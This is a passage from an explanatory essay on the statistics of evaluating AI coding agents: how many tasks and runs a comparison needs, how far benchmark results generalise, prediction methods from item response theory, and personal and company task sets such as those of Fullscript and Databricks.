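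If she has to pick a tool now, A is the better bet. A *p*-value of 0.22 doesn't mean that the tools are equally good. If she considered every possible split of the disagreements equally likely before the test, A's five wins to one should make her 94% sure that A would win most future disagreements. If she instead had good reason to expect the tools to be close, as strong as having already seen 18 disagreements split evenly, she should be only 79% sure. That may be enough if the tools cost the same, but not if A costs five times as much.

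Showing that two things are nearly equal takes a much larger comparison. *Change2Task* (2026) compared two versions of 200 coding tasks, using four agents and three runs of each version. Of 2,400 matched pairs, 133 favoured one version and 135 the other. The estimated difference in success rate was 0.08 percentage points, with an interval from −1.3 to +1.4. The interval was calculated as if the pairs were independent, but they come from only 200 tasks, so it may be somewhat too narrow.

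### Variation between tasks and between runs

A coding agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The engineer might therefore run each task several times, and she has to decide whether her money is better spent on more runs or more tasks. If she runs each of *n* tasks *k* times, the variance of the average score is

between / *n* + within / (*nk*).

"Between" is the variance of the tool's true success rate from task to task. "Within" is the variance from run to run on the same task, averaged over tasks. A task that the tool solves half the time has a run-to-run variance of 0.25, while one that it always or never solves has a variance of zero. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but repeating runs on the same tasks shrinks only the second.

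Miller works through a case in which the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Running every task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running each four times cuts it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of tasks.

An agent's results may vary between runs on only a small part of a task set. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a small coding agent eight times on 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and solved 10 every time, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35.

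Twenty tasks run five times each give 100 results, but less precision than 100 tasks run once. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested files of instructions about a repository on 15 to 17 tasks, with three runs of each. It correctly averaged the three runs before any comparison, so that each task counted once. Claude passed 53.3% of its runs without the files and 55.6% with them. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

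### Ten tasks from private codebases

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark unrelated to Kim and colleagues' RealSWE. Its tasks come from private production codebases that the company licensed from other firms. In one task, an agent has to repair a billing service so that each business charges the right tax and exempt customers pay none. These tasks are probably much closer to many engineers' work than open-source bug fixes are, but there are only ten. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted every task eight times, for a total of 640 runs.

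| Model and harness | Runs passed, out of 80 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6, Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 13 | 16.2% |

The precision of the top score depends mostly on how much Fable 5.1's success rate varies from task to task. The assumed standard deviation is 0.35, or 35 percentage points. This is a guess, but results on SWE-bench Verified make it reasonable. The formula above converts the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found there, at each model's recommended settings, into standard deviations between tasks of 0.29 to 0.41.

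The between-task variance is then 0.35², or 0.1225. For a tool that passes 38.8% of its runs, the two kinds of variance add up to 0.388 × 0.612, or about 0.237, which leaves 0.115 for variation within tasks. The standard errors for several designs follow:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 1 run each | 10 | 15.4 |
| 10 tasks, 8 runs each (Real-SWE) | 80 | 11.7 |
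| 10 tasks, 16 runs each | 160 | 11.4 |
| 20 tasks, 8 runs each | 160 | 8.3 |
| 80 tasks, 1 run each | 80 | 5.4 |

Doubling the runs per task would barely reduce the error, while doubling the number of tasks would cut it by almost a third. Running 80 tasks once each, instead of ten tasks eight times, would cut it by more than half, but writing 80 tasks from private codebases would take far more work. If the standard deviation between tasks were 0.25 instead of 0.35, the error for Real-SWE would be about 9 points, and if it were 0.45, about 14 points.

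With an error of 11.7 points, Fable 5.1's true success rate on tasks like these could be from about 16% to 62%. Even this range is too narrow, because it comes from applying the bell-curve formula to only ten tasks.

Comparisons between the tools are more precise because all eight configurations attempted the same tasks. If we also assume that two tools' success rates on individual tasks correlate at 0.7, the difference between first and second place has a standard error of about 10 points, twice the observed gap of 5. The gap of 22.5 points between first and last is a little over two standard errors. That is reasonable evidence that Fable 5.1 is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at such work, but the order of the tools in between is mostly uncertain.

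Some published margins of error cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on 32 web applications, repeated its full evaluation three times for some models and warns that the resulting standard deviations do not cover the choice of applications. Epoch AI notes that the DeepSWE leaderboard's confidence interval also covers only run-to-run variation. For a tool that scores 70% on DeepSWE's 113 tasks with four runs each, and again assuming a standard deviation of 0.35, such an interval would be about 3 percentage points either side, compared with about 7 if it also included the choice of tasks.

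### Repeating a single task

Because one run of one task is so unreliable, a quick trial of a new tool can mislead. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu (2026) tested "caveman mode", an instruction that tells an agent to write tersely to save money. The task was to make a program run faster. After two runs of each, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $12.45 with the instruction and $40.38 without it. After 50 runs, the averages were $17.97 and $24.21, so the estimated saving fell from 69% to 26%.

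The quality of the results varied just as much. Across the 50 runs, the speed of the finished program had a standard deviation of 0.075, where 1 is the speed of the original. Among all the GPT models and settings Luu tried, the best and worst average speeds differed by only 0.069. If every setting varied this much, comparing one run of the best with one run of the worst would rank them in the wrong order about one time in four.

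Fifty runs of one task also cannot show how an instruction affects other tasks. The terse instruction probably gave slightly faster programs on the first task, but probably worse results on two others, one of them very similar to the first. Luu wrote each task in about 15 seconds and warns against reading much into the individual results.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, found the same problem on a task to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Accuracy typically varied more between identical runs than between the six averages. If they had compared two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that comparing the agents reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

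Repeated attempts can still help an engineer get a task done. Choosing the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the task's rules, reliably gave a more accurate program than a single attempt. This works because she needs only one good result and doesn't have to know which agent is better on average.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Miller gives a formula for planning the size of a comparison. If two tools attempt the same *n* tasks *k* times each and truly differ by *δ*, the number of tasks needed is about

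*n* = 7.85 × (*ω*² + *σ*<sub>A</sub>²/*k* + *σ*<sub>B</sub>²/*k*) / *δ*².

Here *ω*² is the variance, from task to task, of the difference between the tools' success rates, and the two *σ*² terms are their within-task variances. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% significance test. The assumptions used for Real-SWE make *ω*² equal to 0.0735 and each *σ*² about 0.115, which gives these numbers of tasks:

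| True difference | 1 run per task | 3 runs per task | 8 runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 950 | 470 | 320 |
| 10 points | 240 | 120 | 80 |
| 20 points | 60 | 30 | 20 |

The smallest numbers are a little too low because the formula assumes a normal distribution. Repeating runs reduces the number of tasks needed more here than it would when estimating one tool's success rate, because comparing tools on the same tasks already removes much of the variation between tasks.

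An engineer could probably detect a lead as large as Fable 5's 21 points over GPT-5.5 with 30 tasks and three runs of each, if that lead carried over to her own work. Detecting a two-point lead would take about 6,000 tasks with one run of each. Models with close scores are hard to tell apart even on professional benchmarks. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* found no statistically significant difference between Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 67.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 63.7%.

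Bjarnason and colleagues give a much smaller figure of nine runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified. Each run covers all 500 tasks, and they ask only whether one agent is better on those tasks. Nine runs can be enough to answer that question but not to show which agent would be better on 500 new tasks.

A significance test also assumes that luck on one task is independent of luck on the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych that compared single scores from pairs of identical systems. The difference was significant in up to 26% of comparisons, where 5% would be normal. For a coding agent, a slow server could affect every task in one afternoon's run. The engineer can reduce this risk by alternating between the tools instead of testing them on different days.

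### Tasks that resemble each other

Twenty tasks carry less information than these figures suggest if they come in groups that tend to pass or fail together. With *m* tasks in each group and a correlation of *ρ* between tasks in the same group, the variance of the score grows by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

In Miller's data from a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated without accounting for this grouping.

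Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores on small sets of SWE-bench Verified tasks vary. Scores on 40 randomly chosen tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. This rose to 9.0 points when the 40 tasks came from just two repositories, making the scores about as imprecise as those from 26 randomly chosen tasks. Results on tasks from the same repository had a correlation of only about 0.04, compared with 0.74 for maths questions made by changing the details of a template.

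An engineer who works in a single repository can ignore differences between repositories. But if her 20 tasks are four problems in five variants each, and the variants are as alike as those maths questions, then by the formula the 20 tasks give only about as much information as five independent ones.

A task set with only a few groups can't reliably show how serious this problem is. Qiu estimated the error by resampling whole repositories. With two repositories, the supposed 95% intervals contained the full benchmark score only 53% of the time. Using the correlation from three earlier agents' results on the same benchmark raised this to 94%. An engineer could make the same correction if she had records of how other tools did on her tasks. She has no such records for her first comparison, so she should avoid near-duplicate tasks.

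## When results on a few tasks support claims about other tasks

The calculations of chance error assumed that the engineer had drawn her tasks at random from her workload. In practice, she may pick the ones she remembers. Adding more tasks chosen this way makes her result more precise, but it doesn't make the result apply to other work. Whether it applies depends on how the tested tasks relate to the target population, meaning all the tasks a claim is about.

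### Five claims from one result

Suppose a tool fixes 24 of 30 bugs from the engineer's project. She could draw several conclusions, each bolder than the one before:

1. The tool can fix one particular bug among the 30.
2. It fixes about 80% of the bugs that come up in her project.
3. It would succeed on about 80% of her whole workload.
4. It is good at programming.
5. It never deletes code that it should have kept.

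A single success shows that the tool can fix a particular bug, if the grade is right and the tool didn't look up the answer. A single failure shows much less, because the tool can pass the same task on the next run.

The claim about other bugs in her project needs more support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) calls it a generalization inference and gives three conditions that together justify it. The test tasks must be independent of the model, so the model must not have been trained on them. They must be independent draws from the same distribution as the tasks the claim is about. There must also be enough of them for the precision the claim requires. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. For example, the engineer could draw her 30 bugs at random from a list of all bugs her team closed last year. Her result would then apply to that list,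 and to next year's bugs if they are similar.

Two of these conditions are hard for public benchmarks to meet. Contamination breaks the independence between tasks and model. SWE-bench's tasks also aren't drawn at random from a defined population of bug reports, so its scores apply only to changes that pass its makers' filters.

Bolder conclusions need further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as

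*M* ∧ *A* → *I*,

which means that the measured scores *M* and the assumptions *A* together imply the conclusion *I*. They illustrate this with ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into classes. To apply an ImageNet result to a different set of photographs, a researcher has to assume that performance carries over. To apply it to image classification in general, the researcher also needs an account of what that ability includes. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a procedure from psychological testing: state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. An engineer who followed it might reduce "good at programming" to "good at fixing bugs in our billing service".

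### The same results with a different mix

A result on one mix of tasks can apply to another mix if the engineer knows the success rate for each kind of task. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, 90% of them bug fixes, and she has the results of two tools:

| | Share of benchmark | Share of her workload | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 90% | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Refactoring | 5% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
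| Questions about code | 5% | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| **Overall, benchmark's mix** | | | **76.5%** | **69.3%** |
| **Overall, her mix** | | | **55.0%** | **64.5%** |

Tool A leads by 7 points on the benchmark, but tool B leads by 9.5 points on her workload. She doesn't need to know her exact mix of tasks to tell which tool leads on it, because if questions stay at 30%, bug fixes would have to make up more than 62% of her work before tool A led.

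She can get the same result by weighting individual tasks. To find a task's weight, she divides that kind of task's share of her workload by its share of the benchmark. The weight is 1/3 for a bug fix, 8 for a refactoring and 6 for a question, so one refactoring task counts as much as 24 bug fixes.

The drawback is a loss of precision, because her estimate now depends mainly on 25 refactoring tasks and 25 questions. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of kind *i* in her workload and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> its share of a benchmark with *n* tasks, the effective sample size is about

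*n* / Σ(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>² / *q*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Here the sum is 0.3²/0.9 + 0.4²/0.05 + 0.3²/0.05 = 5.1. The 500 tasks therefore give about the same precision as 98 tasks in her proportions (500/5.1), assuming that results vary about equally within each kind. Tool A's 55% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, compared with 4 points if the 500 tasks had followed her mix. Ten times as many bug fixes would barely reduce that margin. Even tool B's lead is uncertain. It is about 1.4 standard errors if the two tools' results on the same task are unrelated, and somewhat more if they tend to succeed on the same tasks.

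A benchmark with equal shares of the three kinds would suit her much better. The sum would be 1.02, and the 500 tasks would be worth 490.

Weighting can't make up for a kind of task that is missing from the benchmark. If the benchmark had no questions about code, their weight would be 0.3 divided by zero. She would know only that tool A's overall rate was between 40% and 70%, and tool B's between 45% and 75%. Tool A would be the better choice if it scored at least 17 points higher than tool B on questions about code, and she would have no data to rule that out.

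Weighting also corrects only for the mix of task types. It assumes that the benchmark's refactoring tasks are about as hard for each tool as her own, although her requests may be shorter and her codebase unfamiliar to the model. She could sort tasks into finer groups, such as by language or request length, but 25 refactoring tasks split among five languages leave only five per language.

### What it would mean to be good at programming

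A claim that a tool is good at programming doesn't specify any tasks. Benchmarks named after a skill invite such claims, but the blogger shash42 writes in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a model that scores 90% on such a benchmark can rarely do 90% of the tasks that involve the skill. One reason is that benchmark makers choose tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check automatically.

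*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a capability precisely. The definition uses a family of tasks, each with a distribution of possible test items and a rule for judging the answers. A capability is any quantity that depends only on how the model's results are distributed on those tasks. The engineer's overall success rate is one capability, and the success rate on a tool's worst kind of task is another. On the second measure, tool B scores 60% and tool A 40%. "Good at programming" can be true or false only after someone has chosen the family of tasks and how to combine the results.

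With this definition, Wu and colleagues can work out how many tests a claim needs. Suppose there are *m* kinds of task, which they call environments, and an evaluator wants to know the success rate on each to within *ε*. They prove that if the kinds are unrelated, the number of tests must grow at least in proportion to

*m* / *ε*².

The proof uses a model whose success rate on each kind of task is slightly above or slightly below one half, decided by a separate coin toss for each kind, so results on one kind give no information about the others. If *n* tests are spread over *m* kinds, at least one kind gets no more than *n*/*m* of them on average, and telling the two possible rates apart takes about 1/*ε*² tests of that kind, where *ε* is the desired precision. For a precision of 5 points, that is about 400 tests per kind, or 1,200 for three kinds and 8,000 for twenty. Estimating only the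 worst kind's success rate is no easier, because any kind might be the worst.

An engineer who wants only her overall success rate can draw tasks at random from her workload. About 400 tasks give the same precision whether the work falls into three kinds or twenty. But the result applies only to that workload, and she may learn little about how the tool does on any one kind of work.

Fewer tests are enough when the environments overlap. Imagine a company with 100 teams, each with its own mix of the same three kinds of task. The company could test a tool separately for each team, or it could run one shared set of tasks and reweight the results 100 times. Wu and colleagues show that the shared set needs a number of tests in proportion to at most

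(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/*δ*) / *ε*²,

where *δ* is the accepted chance that any of the estimates is off by more than *ε*. *V* measures how badly the best possible shared set fits the team it suits least. For a given team and shared set, the mismatch is Σ(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>²/*q*<sub>*i*</sub>) − 1, so 1 plus the mismatch is the same factor that reduced 500 tasks to 98. To keep a few heavily weighted tasks from dominating, the method splits the results into blocks and takes the median of the block averages.

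With equal shares of the three kinds, 1 + *V* is at most 3, even if some teams only do refactoring. Testing each team separately by a similar method would require a number of tests proportional to 100 × log(*m*/*δ*)/*ε*², about 33 times as many.

This saving requires no assumptions about how the model works, which is especially useful for testing commercial tools. But the shared set must include every kind of task that any team has. Wu and colleagues also assume that the evaluator knows each environment exactly, whereas an engineer has only a rough idea of her own mix of tasks. The 100 teams would also have to mean the same thing by "refactoring", which may be the hardest condition to meet.

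### Claims that a tool never fails

Rare failures hardly affect an average, but one failure disproves the claim that a tool never deletes code it should have kept. Wu and colleagues prove that a practical number of tests can't in general establish such a claim if the evaluator sees only the model's answers and knows little about how the model works.

The proof compares two programs. One is always right, and the other fails on a single block of consecutive inputs, placed at random among all possible inputs. An evaluator can tell them apart only if a test happens to fall inside the block. With 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs, *T* tests and a block of *W* inputs, the chance of this is at most

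*TW* / 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs, so a billion tests would find a block of 201 failures at most 18% of the time. The flawed program can be very simple, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. Knowing that a program is small therefore doesn't rule out such failures. The proof still works even when the tests far outnumber the bits needed to describe the program.

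This result concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that coding agents usually have failures hidden this way. But an agent could plausibly have a similar flaw, such as deleting the wrong file only when a folder name contains an unusual character.

Results on a few tasks can support claims about other tasks if the evaluator knows enough about the model. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether a chosen subset of the input's bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that a program computes some parity function, 20 random tests will therefore detect a wrong one with a probability of more than 99.9999%.

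Nobody knows a comparable rule for coding agents. If one kind of failure would be disastrous, making it impossible protects the engineer better than running more tests. For example, she can deny the agent access to the production database.

### Item response theory

Researchers who want to learn more from fewer tasks have to assume some structure in how models succeed and fail. The most common approach is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams and which testing organisations have used for the SAT. It places people and questions on a single scale. In the simplest version, a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *β* with probability

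1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *β*)</sup>).

A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of solving a task with a difficulty of −1, a 50% chance if the difficulty is 1, and a 12% chance if it is 3. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar formula for whole benchmarks.

Researchers estimate the difficulty of each task from the results of many earlier models, a step called calibration. They then run a new model on a few of the tasks and estimate its ability from the results. They can use these estimates to calculate the model's chance of solving each remaining task, and so predict its full score.

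Some tasks give far more information about a model's ability than others. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task, that information is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%. A task at that level gives about as much information as five tasks that the model has a 95% chance of solving. Adding up information across tasks assumes that only ability links a model's results on them. The forum post *enough is enough measuring diminishing returns to benchmark* points out that real tasks break this assumption, so each additional task contributes less than the theory predicts.

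Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) popularized the approach for language models in *tinyBenchmarks*. One of their tests used MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions that 395 models had already answered. They calibrated the questions on three-quarters of the models, grouped questions with similar properties, and kept the most typical question from each of 100 groups. A new model's predicted score combined its results on these 100 questions with its estimated chances of answering the rest correctly. For the most recent models, the predictions were off by about 2 points on average.

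The method works because about 300 models had already answered every question. An engineer's private tasks have no such history, so she can't shorten her first comparison this way. The method also estimates only the score on MMLU's 14,000 questions, and even a perfect estimate wouldn't show how that score relates to any other work.

### Predictions for new coding tasks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to predict how agents would do on coding tasks that no agent had attempted. They estimated each task's difficulty from its description, repository, tests and reference solution. To do this, they either had a language model rate features such as how much specialist knowledge the task required, or converted the text directly into numbers. They also treated an agent's ability as the sum of one part for the model and one for the harness, which let them combine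 leaderboards that had many models or harnesses in common but few pairings of the two.

They measured their predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The table compares the predictions with a simple baseline, such as the agent's average success rate on other tasks, and with a version of the method with access to all the results. GSO is a benchmark whose tasks involve making software faster.

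| Left out of the calibration | Benchmark | Baseline | Prediction | With all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Some of the tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Some combinations of model and harness | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Some combinations of model and harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
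| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| The whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The predictions were excellent for new combinations of a known model and harness, because other agents had already attempted the same tasks. They were good for new tasks from a familiar benchmark and much weaker for a whole new benchmark. The two figures for whole new benchmarks are the best results from three versions of the method, and combining both kinds of task features gave only 0.674 and 0.719.

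An engineer's private tasks are most like a whole new benchmark. Predictions with an AUC of about 0.7 could help her guess which of her tasks will be hard for an agent. She can't use the AUC to judge how well they predict the agent's success rate, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If every predicted probability were twice as high as it should be, the AUC would be the same.

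Ge and colleagues also tested whether earlier results could shorten an evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, where a full run costs an average of $350 to $500. They took 30 combinations of model and harness and estimated each one's ability from other agents' results before it had attempted any tasks. The average error was 0.79 on the ability scale, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 69%. An evaluator without this starting estimate needed about ten randomly chosen tasks to match that accuracy. After that, choosing tasks with a success chance near 50% worked better than choosing at random for a while, but by about 40 tasks random choice worked just as well.

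The method doesn't work for a model or harness missing from the calibration data. That rules out newly released models, which engineers often want to test.

### Stronger models and unfamiliar harnesses

Maia Polo and colleagues warned that their predictions could fail if models improved quickly, or if a new model failed easy questions while solving hard ones. Later studies confirmed that a jump in ability is a serious problem. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), Zhang, Dorner and Hardt compared 11 ways of estimating a full score from 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks. They calibrated the methods first on a random selection of models and then only on the weaker half, with the top 30% as the models to predict. The table gives the average error in points for four of the methods:

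| Method | Calibrated on similar models | Calibrated on weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory, as in *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with a correction from earlier models | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression was the best method for familiar models, but for stronger models it was nearly three times as bad as a plain average. It had learned how a few results relate to the full score among weak models, and that relationship did not hold for strong ones. The plain average doesn't use earlier models, so it can't go wrong this way.

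The last method in the table predicts each result from earlier models' results, then uses the random sample to correct the predictions' average error. It beat the plain average in both settings, but only slightly for stronger models. Doubling the random sample to 100 questions cut the error for those models to 3.1 points, lower than any of the 11 methods achieved with 50.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same weakness in their own, more accurate method. When the new models were stronger than those used for calibration, its typical error rose from 1.9 to 11.4 points, while a random sample's error hardly changed (3.5 to 3.8). The share of model pairs the method ranked in the right order fell from about 92% to 76%. Leaving all the models from one family out of calibration did almost no harm, so the method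 has less trouble with unfamiliar families than with stronger models. Coding scores have risen quickly, which makes this weakness a problem for predicting them.

These two studies used tests of language models answering questions. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) covers eight agent benchmarks, where a new harness can also make the predictions less accurate. It reports rank correlation, which reflects how well a subset of tasks preserves the order of the agents, and *R*², the share of the variation in full scores that the predictions account for. With the best selection method for each benchmark, leaving out one agent at a time gave a rank correlation of 0.95 and an *R*² of 0.90. Leaving out a whole harness lowered the rank correlation only to 0.92, but *R*² fell to 0.65.

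Rankings are more robust than scores because they don't change when all the scores shift or stretch alike. Ndzomga therefore recommends that leaderboards run new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved, and report rankings instead of scores. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. Choosing the hardest tasks works very badly, because a task that every agent fails can't help rank them.

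The high rank correlations are less useful to an engineer than they look. The agents varied widely in ability, which makes them easier to rank than two agents of similar ability. The subset is also part of the benchmark whose ranking it predicts, so some agreement is automatic. Ndzomga notes that benchmark tasks are a convenience sample, so reproducing the benchmark's ranking of agents doesn't show that the ranking holds for other work. Selecting the subset also requires results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and a sudden improvement in models can make the subset out of date.

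Any single random subset may be unrepresentative by chance. Ndzomga drew many random subsets of about 20 tasks from a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The subsets' rank correlations with the full set averaged 0.90, but the lowest was 0.70. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) likewise describes random subsets as often very good but unstable. An engineer who draws one small sample can't tell from its results whether it is unrepresentative.

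A new model's scores on whole benchmarks can also be predicted from its own results on other benchmarks, those of earlier models, or both. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested this on 27 models. For each one, it predicted the remaining scores from one, five or ten of the model's own scores and data from models released before it. The model's own few scores helped the predictions more than adding more earlier models to the data did.

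### Conditions for generalising

Taken together, the theory and the experiments give an engineer these conditions for applying a result to tasks she has not tested:

- She can name the target population and how she combines results across it, for example as an average or as the rate on the worst kind of task.
- Every kind of task in the population appears in the test set. If the proportions differ, she knows them well enough to reweight the results.
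- Within each kind, the test tasks resemble the others in whatever affects success, including the requests, the codebase, the harness and the standard of grading.
- Nobody trained or tuned the tool on the test tasks.
- The effective number of tasks, after any weighting, is large enough for the decision.
- If she relies on a calibrated model to fill in missing results, the calibration covers similar tasks and tools at least as strong as the new one.
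- If she claims that a tool never fails in some way, she has grounds beyond test results, such as a restriction that makes the failure impossible.

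## Building and reading a task set for one engineer

Many people already try tools on their own work. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical users. Of these, 82% had judged a model by its results on their own prompts or tasks, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

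Their experiment supports the habit. A language model rewrote short coding problems to suit four invented users, one of them a beginner, and AI judges chose between two models' answers from each user's point of view. When they judged as the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original problems, 6% after neutral rewording and 77% after rewording for the beginner. Real users might choose differently from AI judges, but the result suggests that which model wins can depend on whose requests and standards the test uses.

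An informal trial is hard to repeat, though, and people tend to remember the striking cases. Some engineers and companies therefore save tasks from their own work and run every new tool on them.

### Personal and company task sets

The researcher Nicholas Carlini made one of the best-known personal task sets. *My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) describes nearly 100 tests drawn from past conversations with language models, such as rewriting a Python function in C to make it faster or turning English sentences into database queries. When a request depended too much on its context to be graded automatically, Carlini wrote a simpler question that kept the essential difficulty. Most tests run the model's code and check the output. In one, the model must write a C program that draws an American flag. The grading script runs the program, has a vision model identify the flag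 in the picture, and checks the reply for "United States" or "USA".

Carlini types each question as in normal use, without tricks to improve the answer. Carlini also doesn't care whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it. That makes sense as long as the same memory would help with future requests, but it leaves the set open to contamination, since anyone can download it. Carlini calls the set "a benchmark for me" and doesn't present it as a measure of general ability.

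In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* (2025), the programmer Edward Yang recommends building such a set during everyday work. Yang adds a task only if a leading model failed it. One task is to take a program that turns terminal recordings into animated images and write a version that produces plain text. The model's first attempt did not reproduce the original program's rules for when to start a new frame.

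For work on an existing project, Yang suggests two ways to save a task. The engineer can save a copy of the code when she makes a request, then later give another tool the same request and code. Or she can save the conversation up to the point where the model went wrong and have a model continue from there. Saved conversations are easier to run, but Yang thinks they work best for testing changes to a prompt, because a different model might have responded differently earlier in the conversation.

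In 2026, the health company Fullscript built a set of 36 tasks from the history of one service, which turns patients' lab results into health interpretations. Its engineers sorted six months of merged changes by the part of the code they touched and chose tasks in roughly those proportions. They gave extra weight to changes in data formats, where a mistake could break another system. Of the tasks, 23 require writing code, and the other 13 cover code review, questions about the repository and design planning.

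Each coding task has hidden fail-to-pass tests, as in SWE-bench. For the other tasks, the grader compares the answer with a hidden checklist. Every attempt gets a verdict of resolved or unresolved, and a score from 0 to 100 for how much of an engineer's work it would save. A breach of clinical safety cuts the score to zero even if all the tests pass.

Fullscript's results show how little 36 tasks can settle. Claude Sonnet resolved 22 tasks in a minimal harness called pi and 18 in Claude Code. The two harnesses got the same result on 30 tasks, so pi must have resolved five of the other six and Claude Code one. A sign test on that split gives a *p*-value of 0.22. In two other Claude Code runs with somewhat different settings, Sonnet resolved 22 and 24 tasks, so its scores in that harness spanned six tasks, more than the four-task gap between harnesses. Fullscript acknowledges that this noise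 exceeds the differences between models. It still made Sonnet its default, because Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were one task apart in the main comparison and Sonnet cost less than half as much.

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues describe a similar set at the data company Databricks. They built tasks from recent human-written changes that came with good tests, and checked each task by hand. When some early scores looked too good, they read the records of the runs, found that agents could recover the merged solution from the project's version history, and cut off access to that history. They sort models into three capability tiers and give little weight to differences of a few points. For instance, they treat GLM 5.2 and Opus 4.8 as tied, and note that GLM cost about a third less per task.

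Databricks kept only self-contained changes with good tests, so its task set leaves out tangled or poorly tested work, as well as questions about code. Its results may therefore not apply to the parts of an engineer's work where she most needs to know which tool is better.

### Tasks chosen because a tool failed

Yang adds only tasks that models have failed, which keeps the set hard enough to be interesting. Yang notes that models can answer most of the one-off questions Yang asks. Because those questions never enter the set, the pass rate is a poor measure of everyday success.

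The rule can also make a new tool look better than it is. Suppose an engineer gives her current tool 100 tasks. It has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 easy ones and a 40% chance of solving each of 40 hard ones, so its true success rate is 70%. She saves the tasks it fails:

| | Tasks | Expected failures, which she saves | Expected successes if she runs the saved tasks again |
|---|---|---|---|
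| Easy | 60 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Hard | 40 | 24 | 9.6 |
| **Total** | **100** | **30** | **15** |

Suppose a new tool comes out that has the same chance as the old one of solving each task. It solves about 15 of the 30 saved tasks, all of which her old tool failed, so she may decide to switch. But the old tool would also solve about 15 on a second attempt. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An unusually bad result is partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat.

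Running the old tool again removes this error but not a second one. Suppose the new tool also succeeds on 70% of her work, but the tasks it finds hard are unrelated to those the old tool finds hard. It will then solve about 21 of the 30 saved tasks, while the old tool solves 15 on its second attempt. The new tool seems to lead by 20 points because the set has a disproportionate share of tasks the old tool finds hard, while it includes tasks the new tool finds hard only by chance.

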